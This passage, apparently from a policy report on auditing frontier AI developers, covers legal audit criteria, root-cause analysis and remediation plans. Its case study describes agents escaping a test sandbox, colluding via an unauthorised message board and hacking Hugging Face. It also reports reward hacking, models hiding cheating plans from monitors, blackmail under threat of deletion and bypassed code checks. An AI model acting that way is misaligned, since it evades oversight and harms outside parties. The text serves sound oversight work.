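It would be safer to tie each finding to the version of the framework in force when the fault arose. The developer could still revise its framework, but the finding would stay open until the developer met the old limit or an outside body accepted the new one.

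A complete ban on changes would go too far. If attackers invent techniques that make the auditor's list of prohibited requests much harder to block, a 2% limit would become stricter than the developer intended, and it might be reasonable to revise it. Senior NRC officials can also depart from the action matrix, but they do not work for the power plant, whereas the people who revise a safety framework work for the developer.

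### Criteria from Europe and the standards bodies

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI specifies more of what a developer's framework must contain than SB 53 does. Independent experts drafted it, and the European Commission published it in July 2025. Companies sign it voluntarily to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, Meta refused, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which applies to the most capable models.

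Some of that chapter is easy to audit. Signatories must report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office by fixed deadlines, from two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for some other serious harms. An auditor can compare when staff learned of an incident with when the company reported it. The main risk is that staff never recognised an event as an incident, which would leave no record to compare.

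Under the Code's central requirement, signatories may go ahead with a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable, but they base that judgement on risk tiers they define themselves. The Code requires the tiers to be measurable, so an auditor could reject one that was too vague to apply. However, the Code contains no number that an auditor could cite against a tier that was clear but far too lenient. It does make changes to a signatory's framework more visible, because the signatory has to record what it changed and why, and send the new version to the AI Office within five business days.

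ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is the international standard for managing AI within an organisation. Certification bodies audit against it much as they do against other management-system standards. An organisation that fails to meet a requirement must deal with the failure, decide whether to remove its cause, take any action needed, and review whether that action worked. An auditor can easily test this by picking a few past failures and asking for the records.

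The weakness is that the organisation chooses its own objectives and decides which risks to accept. A developer whose filter let through 14% of prohibited requests could, in principle, hold a valid certificate if it had assessed the risk by its own method and formally accepted it. The certificate would be evidence that the company is orderly, and orderly companies probably repair faults more reliably, but it would not show whether the filter was good enough.

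The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, addresses failed audits more directly. One control in its AI Controls Matrix requires model providers, among others, to maintain a risk-based corrective action plan for audit findings and report progress to the relevant people. An auditor could ask for the plan and the progress reports and check whether the company was following the plan. But the control sets no deadline for repairs and no minimum result, so a slow and unambitious plan could satisfy it.

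The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are also preparing standards to support the AI Act, mainly for "high-risk" systems such as those that employers use to screen job applicants. A draft on quality management, released for public comment in October 2025, supports the Act's requirement that providers set procedures for testing a system before, during and after development, and decide how often to use them. An auditor could check that the tests took place on schedule, but the provider would still have chosen the schedule. The draft was also written for products with a narrower range of uses than a general-purpose model, which could help with tasks as different as a cyberattack and a job application.

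Many AI standards exist, but auditors lack one that specifies how well a frontier developer's safeguards have to work. One international committee alone has published more than 20 AI standards, according to the Business Software Alliance (2026), a trade group whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft.

### California's SB 813

California came close to passing a law on certifying AI models, SB 813, in 2026. The successive texts in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) show that, in the earliest version, the state's attorney general would have approved private organisations to certify models. A developer could then have used a model's certificate as a defence if somebody sued over an injury. Legislators later weakened this defence to a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, which the injured person could try to rebut.

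A later version dropped the certificates and gave a public commission the task of developing standards. Amendments on August 24 removed the commission and the provisions for the state to develop minimum and advanced safety standards, a change the Business Software Alliance welcomed. The Assembly passed the final bill by 67 votes to 6, according to LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026), and Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on September 9.

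Under California's current law, SB 813, the state chooses auditors and leaves most of the criteria to them. The Government Operations Agency will designate "independent verification organizations", auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks, under rules on independence and competence. Each applicant must tell the agency "the benchmarks, technologies, metrics, and methodologies" it proposes to use. The agency can check whether an application includes these, but that requirement applies to the auditor, and SB 813 contains no safety requirement that a developer could fail.

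The agency must also convene working groups to gather views on which standards to identify. The groups must include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. Their work could eventually produce criteria for developers, but the law does not specify how a standard discussed by a working group becomes officially "identified", or who decides.

Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, in *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, describes the law as a voluntary, flexible framework that takes effect on January 1. The agency originally had until the start of 2028 to publish its requirements for auditors, but Newsom moved the deadline up to May 1, 2027 in the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), signed nine days after the bill. Designated organisations must report each year on their standards and methods, starting no sooner than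 12 months after designation. If the agency designates the first ones in May 2027, the legislature will receive its first report in May 2028 at the earliest.

No developer has to hire one of these organisations or undergo an audit to build or sell AI in California. But if somebody sues a developer for harm that its AI caused, the fact that an audit took place under an identified standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. The law also does not make a company liable solely for failing to meet a standard.

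The provision on lawsuits could help either the developer or the person suing, because it refers to an audit that has been performed, whether or not the developer passed. A developer with a clean result would presumably offer it as evidence of care. An injured person might cite a failed finding that the developer had left unfixed for a year. That would give developers a good reason to fix what auditors find, but it could also persuade a cautious company lawyer that it is safest not to commission an audit.

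### A minimum that the state would set

Newsom's executive order also asked for advice on stronger rules. One idea was for outsiders to verify developers' safety frameworks under standards that a verification organisation had found adequate. This would have let the verifier judge the quality of the criteria as well as the developer's compliance with them.

The Government Operations Agency went further in *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, which it wrote after consulting four outside experts and the state's emergency services office. The governor released the report on November 18, 2026. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the report recommends that the state set baseline standards that all AI companies must follow, and that companies undergo independent testing at every stage of training, development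 and deployment. Less than three months earlier, legislators had removed state-written standards from SB 813.

Under the proposal, the state would write the standards for safety, security and transparency. Licensed verification organisations would turn them into test procedures, assess developers continuously and give regulators their unredacted findings, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, which relays a report by Anadolu Agency. That article applies the baseline duty to major developers of advanced models, whereas the governor's summary refers to all AI companies. A legislature would have to decide which companies to cover, because continuous testing that a frontier developer could afford might ruin a small start-up.

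A baseline set by the state would largely solve the problem of developers writing their own criteria, because a developer could not escape a finding that it fell below the minimum by editing its framework. It could still promise more than the minimum in that framework and later withdraw the extra promise.

CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports a recommendation to require developers of large systems to demonstrate that they can shut down their models in an emergency. This recommendation is already specific enough to imagine how an audit might work. An auditor could order an unannounced shutdown drill and time it. A successful drill would be good evidence that the developer can shut down the copies on its own servers, but not that it can shut down stolen copies.

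Nobody has yet written the baseline standards, so it is too early to judge how testable the rest would be. The recommendations have no legal force, and legislators could not propose bills on them until they returned to Sacramento on December 7. The governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, promised quick action on incident reporting and shutdown powers, which are easier to legislate than a full set of safety standards. The report covers only catastrophic risk, not harms such as automated discrimination. Anthropic welcomed the report in general terms. Cuéllar, now the company's chief global affairs officer, said it advanced the conversation on independent evaluation.

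### The danger of freezing immature methods

The Business Software Alliance opposed official criteria in a letter to McNerney on August 25, while SB 813 was still before the Assembly. It argued mainly that AI auditing is too new. The right method depends on the type of system, the risk and the purpose of the assessment, so a state that approves auditors and their methods now may favour particular benchmarks before anyone knows which ones work. The alliance also warned that customers and courts may trust a state-designated auditor more than its methods deserve. It noted that SB 813 did not require applicants to show a minimum level of experience or have their methods independently validated.

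It also objected to the provision on lawsuits. If a court can treat an audit as relevant evidence, companies may feel they have to buy one to protect themselves, even if the law calls audits voluntary. They also could not know in advance which standards would count. The enacted law only partly addresses this. Failing to meet a standard does not by itself make a company liable, but the text does not prevent a plaintiff from pointing out that the company never had an audit.

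The worry about immature methods is well founded. A law that named specific test questions would become less effective over time, since developers could train their models on the questions and attackers would move on to new techniques. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks as a system changes, and amending a statute usually takes much longer.

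But legislators can set a required result without prescribing how to test for it. The November proposal does roughly this by leaving the test procedures to verification organisations, which could replace an outdated test without waiting for a new law. SB 813 also requires the agency to review its criteria regularly and revise them as technology and best practice change. Neither arrangement guarantees timely revisions, but both are more flexible than the objection implies.

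Immature methods are used even without official criteria. Developers already decide whether to release models based on their own tests, which draw on the same young science. Without outside criteria, each company chooses how to judge its own product and can pick a method that favors it.

The alliance would prefer California to build on international standards, and to require risk management programmes and impact assessments for high-risk uses of AI. International standards have the real advantage of sparing companies from meeting different rules in every state. The November report seems to agree in part, since it recommends that the state's standards refer to national and international ones. Impact assessments might help a company find faults earlier, but they are less of an answer because the company normally carries them out itself and would still be judging its own work.

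Waiting for the science to mature also has risks. The governor's office cites dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped testing environments and exploited weaknesses in outside platforms. The office advocates for the new rules, and its count does not prove that audit criteria would have prevented any of the incidents. Still, they weaken the case for letting developers alone write their criteria until better methods arrive. The alliance has a strong argument against writing a particular benchmark into law, but that argument is much weaker against a minimum result that the state reviews every year.

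### Process and outcomes

Much of this disagreement depends on what kind of criterion the state would write. A process criterion requires the developer to do something, such as run a test or keep a record, while an outcome criterion requires a result. The table gives invented examples of both.

| Safeguard | A criterion on process | A criterion on outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse filter | Staff test the filter on the exact build before each release | No more than 2% of the prohibited requests on the auditor's list get through |
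| Protection of model weights | Managers review every month who has access to the weights | A red team with an ordinary employee's access fails to copy the weights in four weeks |
| Emergency shutdown | The company has a written plan and a named person in charge | Staff stop every running copy on the company's servers within 30 minutes in an unannounced drill |

Process criteria take less work to check, and people can agree on them while the science is still unsettled. Checking them can also show why a fault arose, which a test result alone cannot. If the filter fails and the auditor knows that nobody tested the final build, the auditor has a place to start looking for the cause. But a developer can satisfy process criteria and still be unsafe, like the invented developer with its twelve completed checklists.

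Outcome criteria are closer to what the public cares about, and they leave the developer free to find its own solution, which partly answers the objection about frozen methods. But a good result under test conditions may not hold elsewhere. If a red team fails to steal a model's weights in four weeks, that shows only that one group with one set of skills could not do it in that time.

The outcomes that matter most are too rare to measure. According to CalMatters, California law defines a catastrophic risk in terms of a single event that could kill more than 50 people or cause $1 billion in theft or property damage. An auditor cannot wait for such events, so it has to use substitutes, such as the share of dangerous requests that get through a filter, and somebody has to judge how closely the substitute reflects the real danger.

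An earlier text of SB 813 defined one kind of audit as a check on whether an AI system met minimum requirements for safety, efficacy, reliability or security under state law. In the bill's last days in the legislature, the final amendments replaced this with a check on the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply. An auditor can complete the new check without finding out how often the safeguards fail.

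A sensible set of criteria would specify both a testing procedure and a required result for the same safeguard. For a filter that blocks prohibited requests, the developer would have to test the exact build and let no more than 2% of those requests through. Somebody other than the developer would need to write the list of test requests and keep it secret, in line with Brundage and colleagues' advice to protect audit criteria against gaming. Otherwise the developer could meet a 2% limit set by the state by choosing requests that its filter already blocks.

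## Finding the cause of a failure

An auditor who gets 14% of prohibited requests past a filter has shown that the filter is too weak, but the developer still has to work out why. The usual method is root-cause analysis. Hospitals have long used it, but their teams often investigate a serious accident and then recommend little more than another training course. AI developers face the same temptation to settle for a weak fix. Their failures can also be harder to explain, because part of the cause may lie inside a trained model, where nobody can simply look it up.

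### From the event to its causes

Analysts first reconstruct the sequence of events from logs, documents and interviews. For each event, they ask what made it possible and what should have stopped it. In the invented filter case, staff might have tested a build on Monday, an engineer might have changed the filter on Tuesday, and a release manager might have ticked "filter test done" and shipped the build on Wednesday.

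The direct cause is the engineer's change on Tuesday. The contributing conditions are what made the change likely or harmful. In this case, the deployment software allowed it, and perhaps the deadline left no time for a second test. The checklist is the control that should have caught the change. A developer that stopped at the direct cause would reprimand the engineer, and a colleague could make the same change next month.

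Every cause has its own causes, so analysts have to decide where to stop. A practical stopping point is a condition that the organisation can change. Stopping at "staff were careless" is too early, because it doesn't explain why safety depended on their care. "The AI industry is competitive" may be true, but a release team can do little about it.

### Three methods and their blind spots

The simplest method, which Toyota made popular in manufacturing, is to ask "why?" about five times in a row. For example, a developer might find that an untested filter shipped because an engineer changed it after the test. Asking why nobody noticed might show that the checklist did not record the build number. Asking why it didn't might show that the checklist's author assumed nobody would change a build after testing.

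A small team can do this in an afternoon. But Card (2017) objects in *The problem with '5 whys'* that the method leads analysts to follow a single causal path, although most accidents have several causes. The chain above, for example, leads to the checklist and never reaches the deployment software. The answers are also limited to what the people in the room already know.

A fault tree starts with the unwanted event and traces the combinations of faults that could cause it. An untested filter ships only if someone changes it after the test and the checklist misses the change. Suppose late changes occur in 30% of releases and an improved checklist misses 5% of them on an ordinary day. The expected rate of releases with an untested filter is 1.5% (0.30 × 0.05).

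Such estimates help analysts see which repair would matter most, but they can be badly wrong if the faults share a cause. Tight deadlines might both cause late changes and make staff rush the checklist. If the checklist then missed 40% of the late changes, the rate would be 12%. Fault trees also leave out anything the analysts did not think of, and they handle management decisions poorly because it is hard to assign a failure rate to a decision.

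Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, developed a broader method called CAST (Causal Analysis based on System Theory). Her *CAST Handbook* (2019) treats an accident as a failure to control a danger, which can happen even when every part works as intended. Analysts identify which people and systems were responsible for controlling the danger, from the software up to the board, and what information each received. They then ask why each person's decisions seemed reasonable at the time.

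In the filter case, managers saw twelve completed checklists for twelve releases, so they had no reason to worry. Adding a field to the checklist would help, but managers would still depend on a form that staff fill in themselves. An analyst using CAST would encourage the developer to also have the deployment software send managers an automatic report. However, CAST takes more time and expertise than the other two methods. It can also produce a long list of factors with no obvious order of importance, which makes it easy to spread responsibility so widely that nobody acts.

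### Strong and weak repairs

Finding the cause of a failure does not guarantee a good repair. In 2015 the National Patient Safety Foundation, a US non-profit, published guidelines called *RCA2* (root cause analysis and actions). *RCA2* uses a scheme from the US Department of Veterans Affairs that generally ranks corrective actions higher the less they depend on people's memory and attention.

| Strength | Typical actions in a hospital | An equivalent for the invented filter |
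|---|---|---|
| Stronger | Redesign equipment or rooms; make the wrong action physically impossible; simplify the process | The deployment software refuses to ship any build that staff have not tested |
| Intermediate | Checklists; software improvements; more staff or a lighter workload | The checklist has a field for the build number |
| Weaker | Training; warnings; double checks; new policies | Managers remind staff to test the final build |

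The guidelines call for at least one stronger or intermediate action after every analysis. The ranking is a rule of thumb, since staff may find a way around a badly designed block, and training is a sensible remedy if they lacked a skill. But people forget reminders, and employees hired later never receive them.

Hospitals often choose the weaker actions. *Our current approach to root cause analysis* (Kellogg et al., 2017) reviewed 302 analyses from eight years at one US academic medical institution. Only 106 of them proposed solutions, 731 in all. The most common were training (20%), process changes (19.6%) and reinforcing existing policy (15.2%). Several types of accident happened again during the eight years despite repeated analyses. The study had no comparison group, so it cannot show that stronger actions would have prevented those accidents.

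The pattern extends beyond one institution. *Are root cause analyses recommendations effective and sustainable?* (Hibbert et al., 2018) examined 227 root cause analyses of the most serious accidents in public hospitals in Victoria, Australia. Of the 1,137 recommendations, 8% were strong, 44% medium and 48% weak. No strong recommendation appeared in 72% of the analyses.

Peerally and colleagues (2017) argue in *The problem with root cause analysis* that the method suffers from the search for a single root cause, poor-quality investigations, and the habit of treating each incident in isolation. They also warn that the interests and relationships of the people involved can shape a report's conclusions.

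That last problem would probably be at least as serious at an AI developer. The company normally investigates itself, and a strong repair may delay a valuable model by months, while a training session for engineers costs almost nothing.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

A serious failure at OpenAI in July 2026 shows what such an analysis can look like in AI. OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit weaknesses in software. It ran them as agents, which could use tools and take many steps without a person directing each one. The agents escaped their isolated test environment and broke into parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

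Finding the cause of an incident is much like finding the cause of a failed audit. On August 26, OpenAI published a technical report with its account of the causes of an incident involving an attack by AI agents, and a plan of repairs. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), published the same day, found that roughly 1,200 agents had used an unauthorised message board and that about 700 of them took part in the attack.

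The timeline in OpenAI's report goes back well before the intrusion.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | How OpenAI responded |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission | The significance was not apparent to the leaders who later handled the July outage |
| June 27 | A monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced the activity to a test of hacking ability | On-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test |
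| July 4–7 | The agents' activity knocked out a shared internal service, and responders found that it had been compromised | OpenAI rebuilt the service, closed the known weakness and restarted the tests |
| July 8–13 | Agents reached the internet by another route and broke into Hugging Face | OpenAI did not detect the intrusion |
| July 19–21 | Another alert led to an investigation | OpenAI stopped the tests, informed Hugging Face and disclosed its role |

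OpenAI's response in early July was a correction without enough corrective action. It removed the weakness it had found, but the agents still had the same tendencies and kinds of task, and a similar environment. They reached the internet again on July 8, a day after the tests resumed. If investigators had stopped asking "why?" when they reached a flaw in the shared service, they would have recommended roughly what OpenAI had already done.

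### Five kinds of cause

OpenAI identifies four patterns in the models' behaviour: cheating to earn a reward, persistence on seemingly impossible tasks, unauthorised communication, and agents adopting goals from one another. It traces some of them to reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success. When agents succeeded by tampering with their surroundings, the reward could strengthen the habit. In one training run that contributed to the main model involved, OpenAI found that this behaviour and the more serious kinds of unauthorised communication had increased over time.

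The two investigations differ on what the agents were trying to achieve. In its technical report, OpenAI describes them as looking for solutions online. METR concluded that the agents seemed to be attacking mainly to find out how the scoring software worked. They could already produce the right answers, but their written reasoning showed that they expected the scorer to reject answers obtained by a forbidden method. OpenAI's scorer made no such check, so the effort was useless. The difference matters for repairs because hiding the answers better would do little to stop an agent that already has them.

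**Test design.** The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. These 198 made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task came up at about 47 times the rate of a solved one ((0.93 ÷ 198) ÷ (0.07 ÷ 700)). METR reports that the test's creators estimate 30–40% of the target programs cannot be exploited in the intended way, though some of the unsolved tasks may just be hard.

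This is strong evidence that broken tasks contributed, but it does not separate their effect from that of other causes. OpenAI also found that agents were more likely to join the board when they were allowed to work for longer, and agents tend to work longest on tasks they cannot solve. METR adds that tens of thousands of agents started at around the same time, some with enough compute to run for days.

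OpenAI had tested the isolated environment, but its containment depended partly on a shared service that agents needed for ordinary work, and the agents found previously unknown flaws in that service. The organisational mistake was to let one service become a way around several restrictions.

**Monitoring.** OpenAI already had monitors that read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes down as it works. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), these monitors did not run on the tests in question. The company estimates that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That is plausible, but OpenAI improved its monitoring for the investigation, already knowing how this incident had happened, so the system may be less likely to catch an unfamiliar one.

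**Management.** Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says OpenAI missed or failed to act on several warnings. OpenAI accepts that it should have responded sooner to some early signals. Investigators using CAST would ask why the staff on call on June 27 thought it reasonable to continue. Perhaps hacking-like activity looked normal during a test of hacking, or nobody had told them what the other team saw in May. OpenAI's report does not explain the decision, and the company says it is still reviewing these processes.

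### How strong the announced repairs are

The table grades the design of OpenAI's main repairs by the logic of *RCA2*, not whether the repairs have worked. The grades are approximate because the guidelines were written for hospitals.

| Kind of cause | Main repair announced | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Model behaviour | Training that rewards agents for staying within their permissions and distrusting unauthorised instructions | Uncertain; hospitals have no close equivalent |
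| Test design | Graders that reward agents for recognising a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely | Uncertain; removing broken tasks would be stronger |
| Containment | Isolated virtual machines, two independent layers of network controls, and no direct internet access for high-risk work | Strong |
| Monitoring | Compulsory chain-of-thought monitoring when models at or above a set capability use tools in training or tests | Intermediate |
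| Management | Clearer rules on when to escalate, who must respond and who can stop a run | Weak on paper; stronger if software enforces them |

OpenAI's plan compares well with the hospital studies because it changes the design of the environment rather than relying mainly on telling employees to be careful. However, part of the plan was unfinished in August, when the company was still building tools to stop tests automatically if staff did not answer an alert.

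Under a new rule, responders to the most severe alerts are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The rule may be more useful than it looks, because staff would need a reason to let a test continue, much as NRC officials need a written reason to be lenient. On June 27, the test continued because staff saw no need to stop it. The rule would help only if the system classed the alert as severe.

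Monitoring deserves an intermediate grade at most because it can miss problems. METR reported in October that a three-week stress test of OpenAI's internal monitoring had found several new vulnerabilities. Whether any of these repairs reduced the rate of misbehaviour is a separate statistical question.

### What the outside investigators could check

METR's investigation supports much of the account of what the agents did, but it was not meant to test the whole causal analysis. Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. The agreed scope excluded how the behaviour arose in training, how well the safeguards worked and whether the planned repairs would work. OpenAI hired the security firm CrowdStrike to help validate key findings, but outsiders still have to trust much of OpenAI's explanation of the training.

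The investigators could not run the main model either, because OpenAI had locked it away after the incident. This was a sensible precaution, but it meant they could not test whether the model would behave differently if, for example, its tasks were solvable. They analyzed about 1,300 transcripts, many millions of words or word fragments long, and had to leave much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, instances of which had taken part in the attack. METR found no sign that GPT-5.6 Sol lied in its analysis but could not rule this out.

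METR took no payment, although it accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth roughly $400,000. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report. METR also acknowledges that it considered how the report's wording might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, but it stands by its conclusions. These facts raise more concern about what the report leaves out than about the accuracy of its findings.

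A month earlier, METR had proposed a much fuller inquiry. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, outside investigators would run every model involved, interview staff, search the training data for similar behaviour and judge whether the developer's fixes addressed the causes. METR expected this to take weeks or months.

Most investigators would have far less evidence. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) points out that public incident databases lack the information needed to find causes, and that a draft of the EU's Code of Practice asked for root-cause analysis without explaining how to do it. Auditors who want a developer to investigate properly should therefore specify which logs, transcripts and model versions it must keep.

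### Causes inside a trained model

An engineer can often trace a fault in ordinary software to a few lines of code, change them and see whether the fault disappears. A model's behaviour comes from billions of numbers that training has adjusted together, so there may be no single place to look. OpenAI thinks the unauthorised communication began when agents generalised from legitimate training in teamwork. Rewards then strengthened the behaviour in rare cases, and the message board gave the agents a way to communicate. Removing any one of these factors might have reduced the behaviour, even if that factor was not the only cause.

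The same action can also have very different explanations. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, an essay on "model forensics", imagines a model that deletes the code monitoring it. Simply blocking destructive commands may be enough if the model was trying to make a program faster, but a model that meant to escape oversight would look for a way around the block. The essay lists ten worrying cases in which a closer look suggested a more benign explanation, such as confusion about the instructions.

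Investigators can test explanations by changing one condition and running the model again. In one experiment the essay describes, Claude Opus 4.1 blackmailed people in 86% of runs when it faced deletion. After researchers removed an instruction for the model to consider its ability to keep pursuing its goals, the rate fell to 18%. The instruction clearly mattered, but the blackmail that remained needs another explanation.

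In a second experiment, a model called Kimi K2 Thinking had to submit some code, but a backlog of errors blocked the submission. In 13% of runs, it bypassed the check instead of fixing the errors. The researchers suspected something like laziness and predicted that the model would cheat less if there were fewer errors, which it did. They also let it choose a narrow review that could hide the bypass. It did not choose that review more often after cheating, although they caution that it might have recognised the test.

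Investigators can run these experiments only if they can reproduce the situation. At a minimum, the developer has to save the full transcript and a copy of the files as they were at the time. Even that would not fully recreate the July intrusion, because the agents interacted with live external services that have since changed.

Retraining can also suppress the symptom of a failure without removing its cause. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, penalised a model when its chain of thought contained plans to cheat. After enough of this training, the model still cheated, but its chain of thought no longer showed the plans. A developer that trains a model against its monitor could easily mistake the resulting drop in alerts for success.

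Safety training can also work in one setting and fail in another. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright et al., 2025) studied a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks and then began to misbehave more widely. Ordinary safety training made it behave well in chat-like tests, but the misbehaviour persisted when it worked as an agent. One remedy that worked was preventing the cheating, which is closer to removing a cause.

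Analysis of training data can help investigators find such causes. OpenAI used automated reviews of millions of past runs to see when certain behaviour became more common during training, but such reviews can't show which rewards produced it. A better test would be ablation, in which the developer removes part of the training data, trains again and compares the results. This could be extremely expensive for a frontier model, so developers would probably have to rely on smaller models or partial training runs.

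Researchers have also tested how much access investigators need. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden aim and asked four teams to find it. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data succeeded, while the team that could only query the model failed. With only four teams and one artificial case, this is limited evidence, but it fits METR's request for deeper access.

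Interpretability research tries to explain a model by examining its internal activity. In *Persona Vectors*, Chen, Arditi and colleagues (2025) found patterns of activity associated with traits such as flattery, and used them to flag training examples likely to strengthen a trait. Investigators could use a similar technique to narrow down which data to examine, although the experiments used fairly small models.

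Tracing a particular decision is harder. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues mapped some of the internal steps behind a model's answers, but reported satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Those prompts were short, whereas the agents at OpenAI worked for days. According to the essay on model forensics, much interpretability work has dealt with single steps or short stretches of reasoning, and researchers do not yet know which methods suit long, complicated tasks.

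For now, these techniques are better at suggesting and eliminating explanations than at proving one. A developer should therefore make at least one repair that would still work if its explanation of the model's behaviour were wrong. Network isolation, for example, can restrict an agent regardless of why it tries to get out.

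## Writing a remediation plan with measurable targets

Once a developer has a plausible explanation for a failure, it has to promise a repair in terms that others can check. A promise to "strengthen monitoring" is almost impossible to break, because buying one more monitoring tool would fulfill it. A useful remediation plan states the expected result, the deadline, and a test that the repair could fail.

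### A sample finding

*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) includes an illustrative finding from an audit of an AI developer. The paper covers internal auditors, who report to the company's own board, but the format would suit a third-party audit equally well.

The imaginary auditors rate the finding as a medium risk. The developer's incident logs keep too little of each conversation for investigators to work out what happened, and routine deletion removed key data before an investigation. This makes a repeat more likely. The auditors recommend keeping data from flagged sessions for a set period, for example 90 days. Management's response refers to a playbook, depends on a legal review and is due in the first quarter.

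This entry has a fault, an effect, a recommendation, an owner and a date, but management could meet the deadline by issuing a new playbook while the software kept deleting conversations. An acceptance test would prevent this. If the developer had promised to keep flagged sessions for 90 days, the auditor could return after 80 days, pick 50 flagged sessions from the first week and ask for the full conversations. If any were missing, the finding would stay open. The plan would also need a temporary measure, such as halting the deletion of flagged sessions during the legal review, if privacy law allows it.

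Under the Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026), an auditor should check that a corrective action plan is clearly tied to the findings, puts the highest risks first, and has formal approval from accountable people, such as machine-learning leads and risk officers. The auditor should also check that the repair is at the right level, which might mean retraining the model, curating its data or changing the infrastructure around it, and that the developer has retested the repaired model, including under attack where relevant. The plan itself must specify what result the model needs to pass that test.

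### Rewriting "strengthen monitoring"

Suppose an auditor finds that a developer's monitoring software misses many forbidden actions by its AI agents. The table shows how the developer could turn "strengthen monitoring" into a testable commitment. Every detail is invented.

| Part of the plan | Entry |
|---|---|
| Finding | The auditor arranged 200 forbidden actions, such as copying passwords, and the monitor flagged 120 of them (60%). |
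| Cause | Research teams could start agents without connecting them to the monitor. |
| Action | The launch software refuses to start an agent that is not connected. |
| Owner | The head of security, by name, with authority over the launch software |
| Deadline | All teams connected within 30 days; acceptance test within 90 days |
| Interim restriction | Research agents have no internet access until the auditor closes the finding. |
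| Measure | The share of arranged forbidden actions that the monitor flags within ten minutes |
| Target | At least 95% |
| Acceptance test | The auditor arranges 400 new forbidden actions that the monitoring team has not seen, and the monitor flags at least 388. |

The action has to address the cause of the failure. If the monitor had been connected everywhere but was too weak to recognise a stolen password, changing the launch software would not have fixed the problem, however strong an action it was. The action's owner also needs the power to carry it out. A safety researcher who has to ask another department to change its software can miss the deadline through no fault of their own.

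An interim restriction protects people while the fault remains and gives the developer a reason to fix it quickly. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) proposes a strict version for staff who cannot explain research that they directed AI systems to do. The staff would have to pause that work, and any release that depends on it, until they had fixed the problem. After repeated failures, their unit would lose its authority to release anything, and the company would have to roll back the affected releases.

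Their restriction at first covers only the affected work, which seems wise. If one faulty monitor could stop all of a company's research, managers would fight the finding much harder, and an auditor might hesitate to report it. But a narrow restriction has to cover everything that depends on the faulty part. In the invented case, taking internet access away from research agents would do little if they could pass messages to product agents that still had it.

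### Activity, control performance and outcomes

A plan can measure what staff did, how well a safeguard works, or how often something bad happens. All three measures are useful, but a system can be dangerous despite a good result on any of them.

| Type of measure | Invented example | What may still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Activity | All 300 engineers have completed training on agent permissions. | The engineers learned little, or the software still lets agents exceed their permissions. |
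| Control performance | The monitor flags 90% of forbidden actions. | Agents attempt far more forbidden actions than before, so more of them get past the monitor. |
| Outcome | Staff record 5 forbidden actions per thousand runs. | The monitor misses most forbidden actions, or agents did mostly easy work that month. |

Activity measures have the same weakness as process criteria, so they should not be enough to close a finding. They are still useful early on, because a developer that has not connected its research agents by day 30 is unlikely to pass a test on day 90.

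Control performance is the share of forbidden actions that the monitor catches, so it can improve even as more of them get past. Suppose agents attempt 100 forbidden actions in a month and the monitor catches 80. A year later, the company runs many more agents, which attempt 500 forbidden actions in a month, and an improved monitor catches 450. The share caught has risen from 80% to 90%, but the number missed has risen from 20 to 50.

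An outcome measure would reveal that increase only if the developer can also count the incidents it missed. Suppose agents take 10 forbidden actions per thousand runs and the monitor catches half, so staff record 5. The developer then improves both the agents and the monitor, so the true rate falls to 8 and the monitor catches 90%. Staff now record about 7, and the recorded rate has risen by over 40% even though the system is safer.

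The solution is to test the monitor separately by staging forbidden actions and counting how many it catches. Dividing the recorded rate by the share caught gives an estimate of the true rate, which in this example is 10 before and 8 after. This works only if the staged actions are about as hard to spot as the real ones. Bodkin and colleagues discuss a proposal by Chan and colleagues to direct an AI system to subvert a company's research, for example by sabotaging experiments, and see whether the company's everyday oversight systems would catch it.

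Frontier developers already publish some relevant figures. According to Bodkin and colleagues, Anthropic has reported on its ability to oversee and intervene in what its research agents do, and OpenAI has reported how often people had to step in during tasks of different lengths. Neither company, however, has proposed a level at which these figures would trigger limits on its work. A remediation plan needs such a level, because otherwise a bad result has no consequence. The Cloud Security Alliance tells auditors to check that decisions to promote a model or roll it back are based on security metrics.

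### How many clean runs are enough

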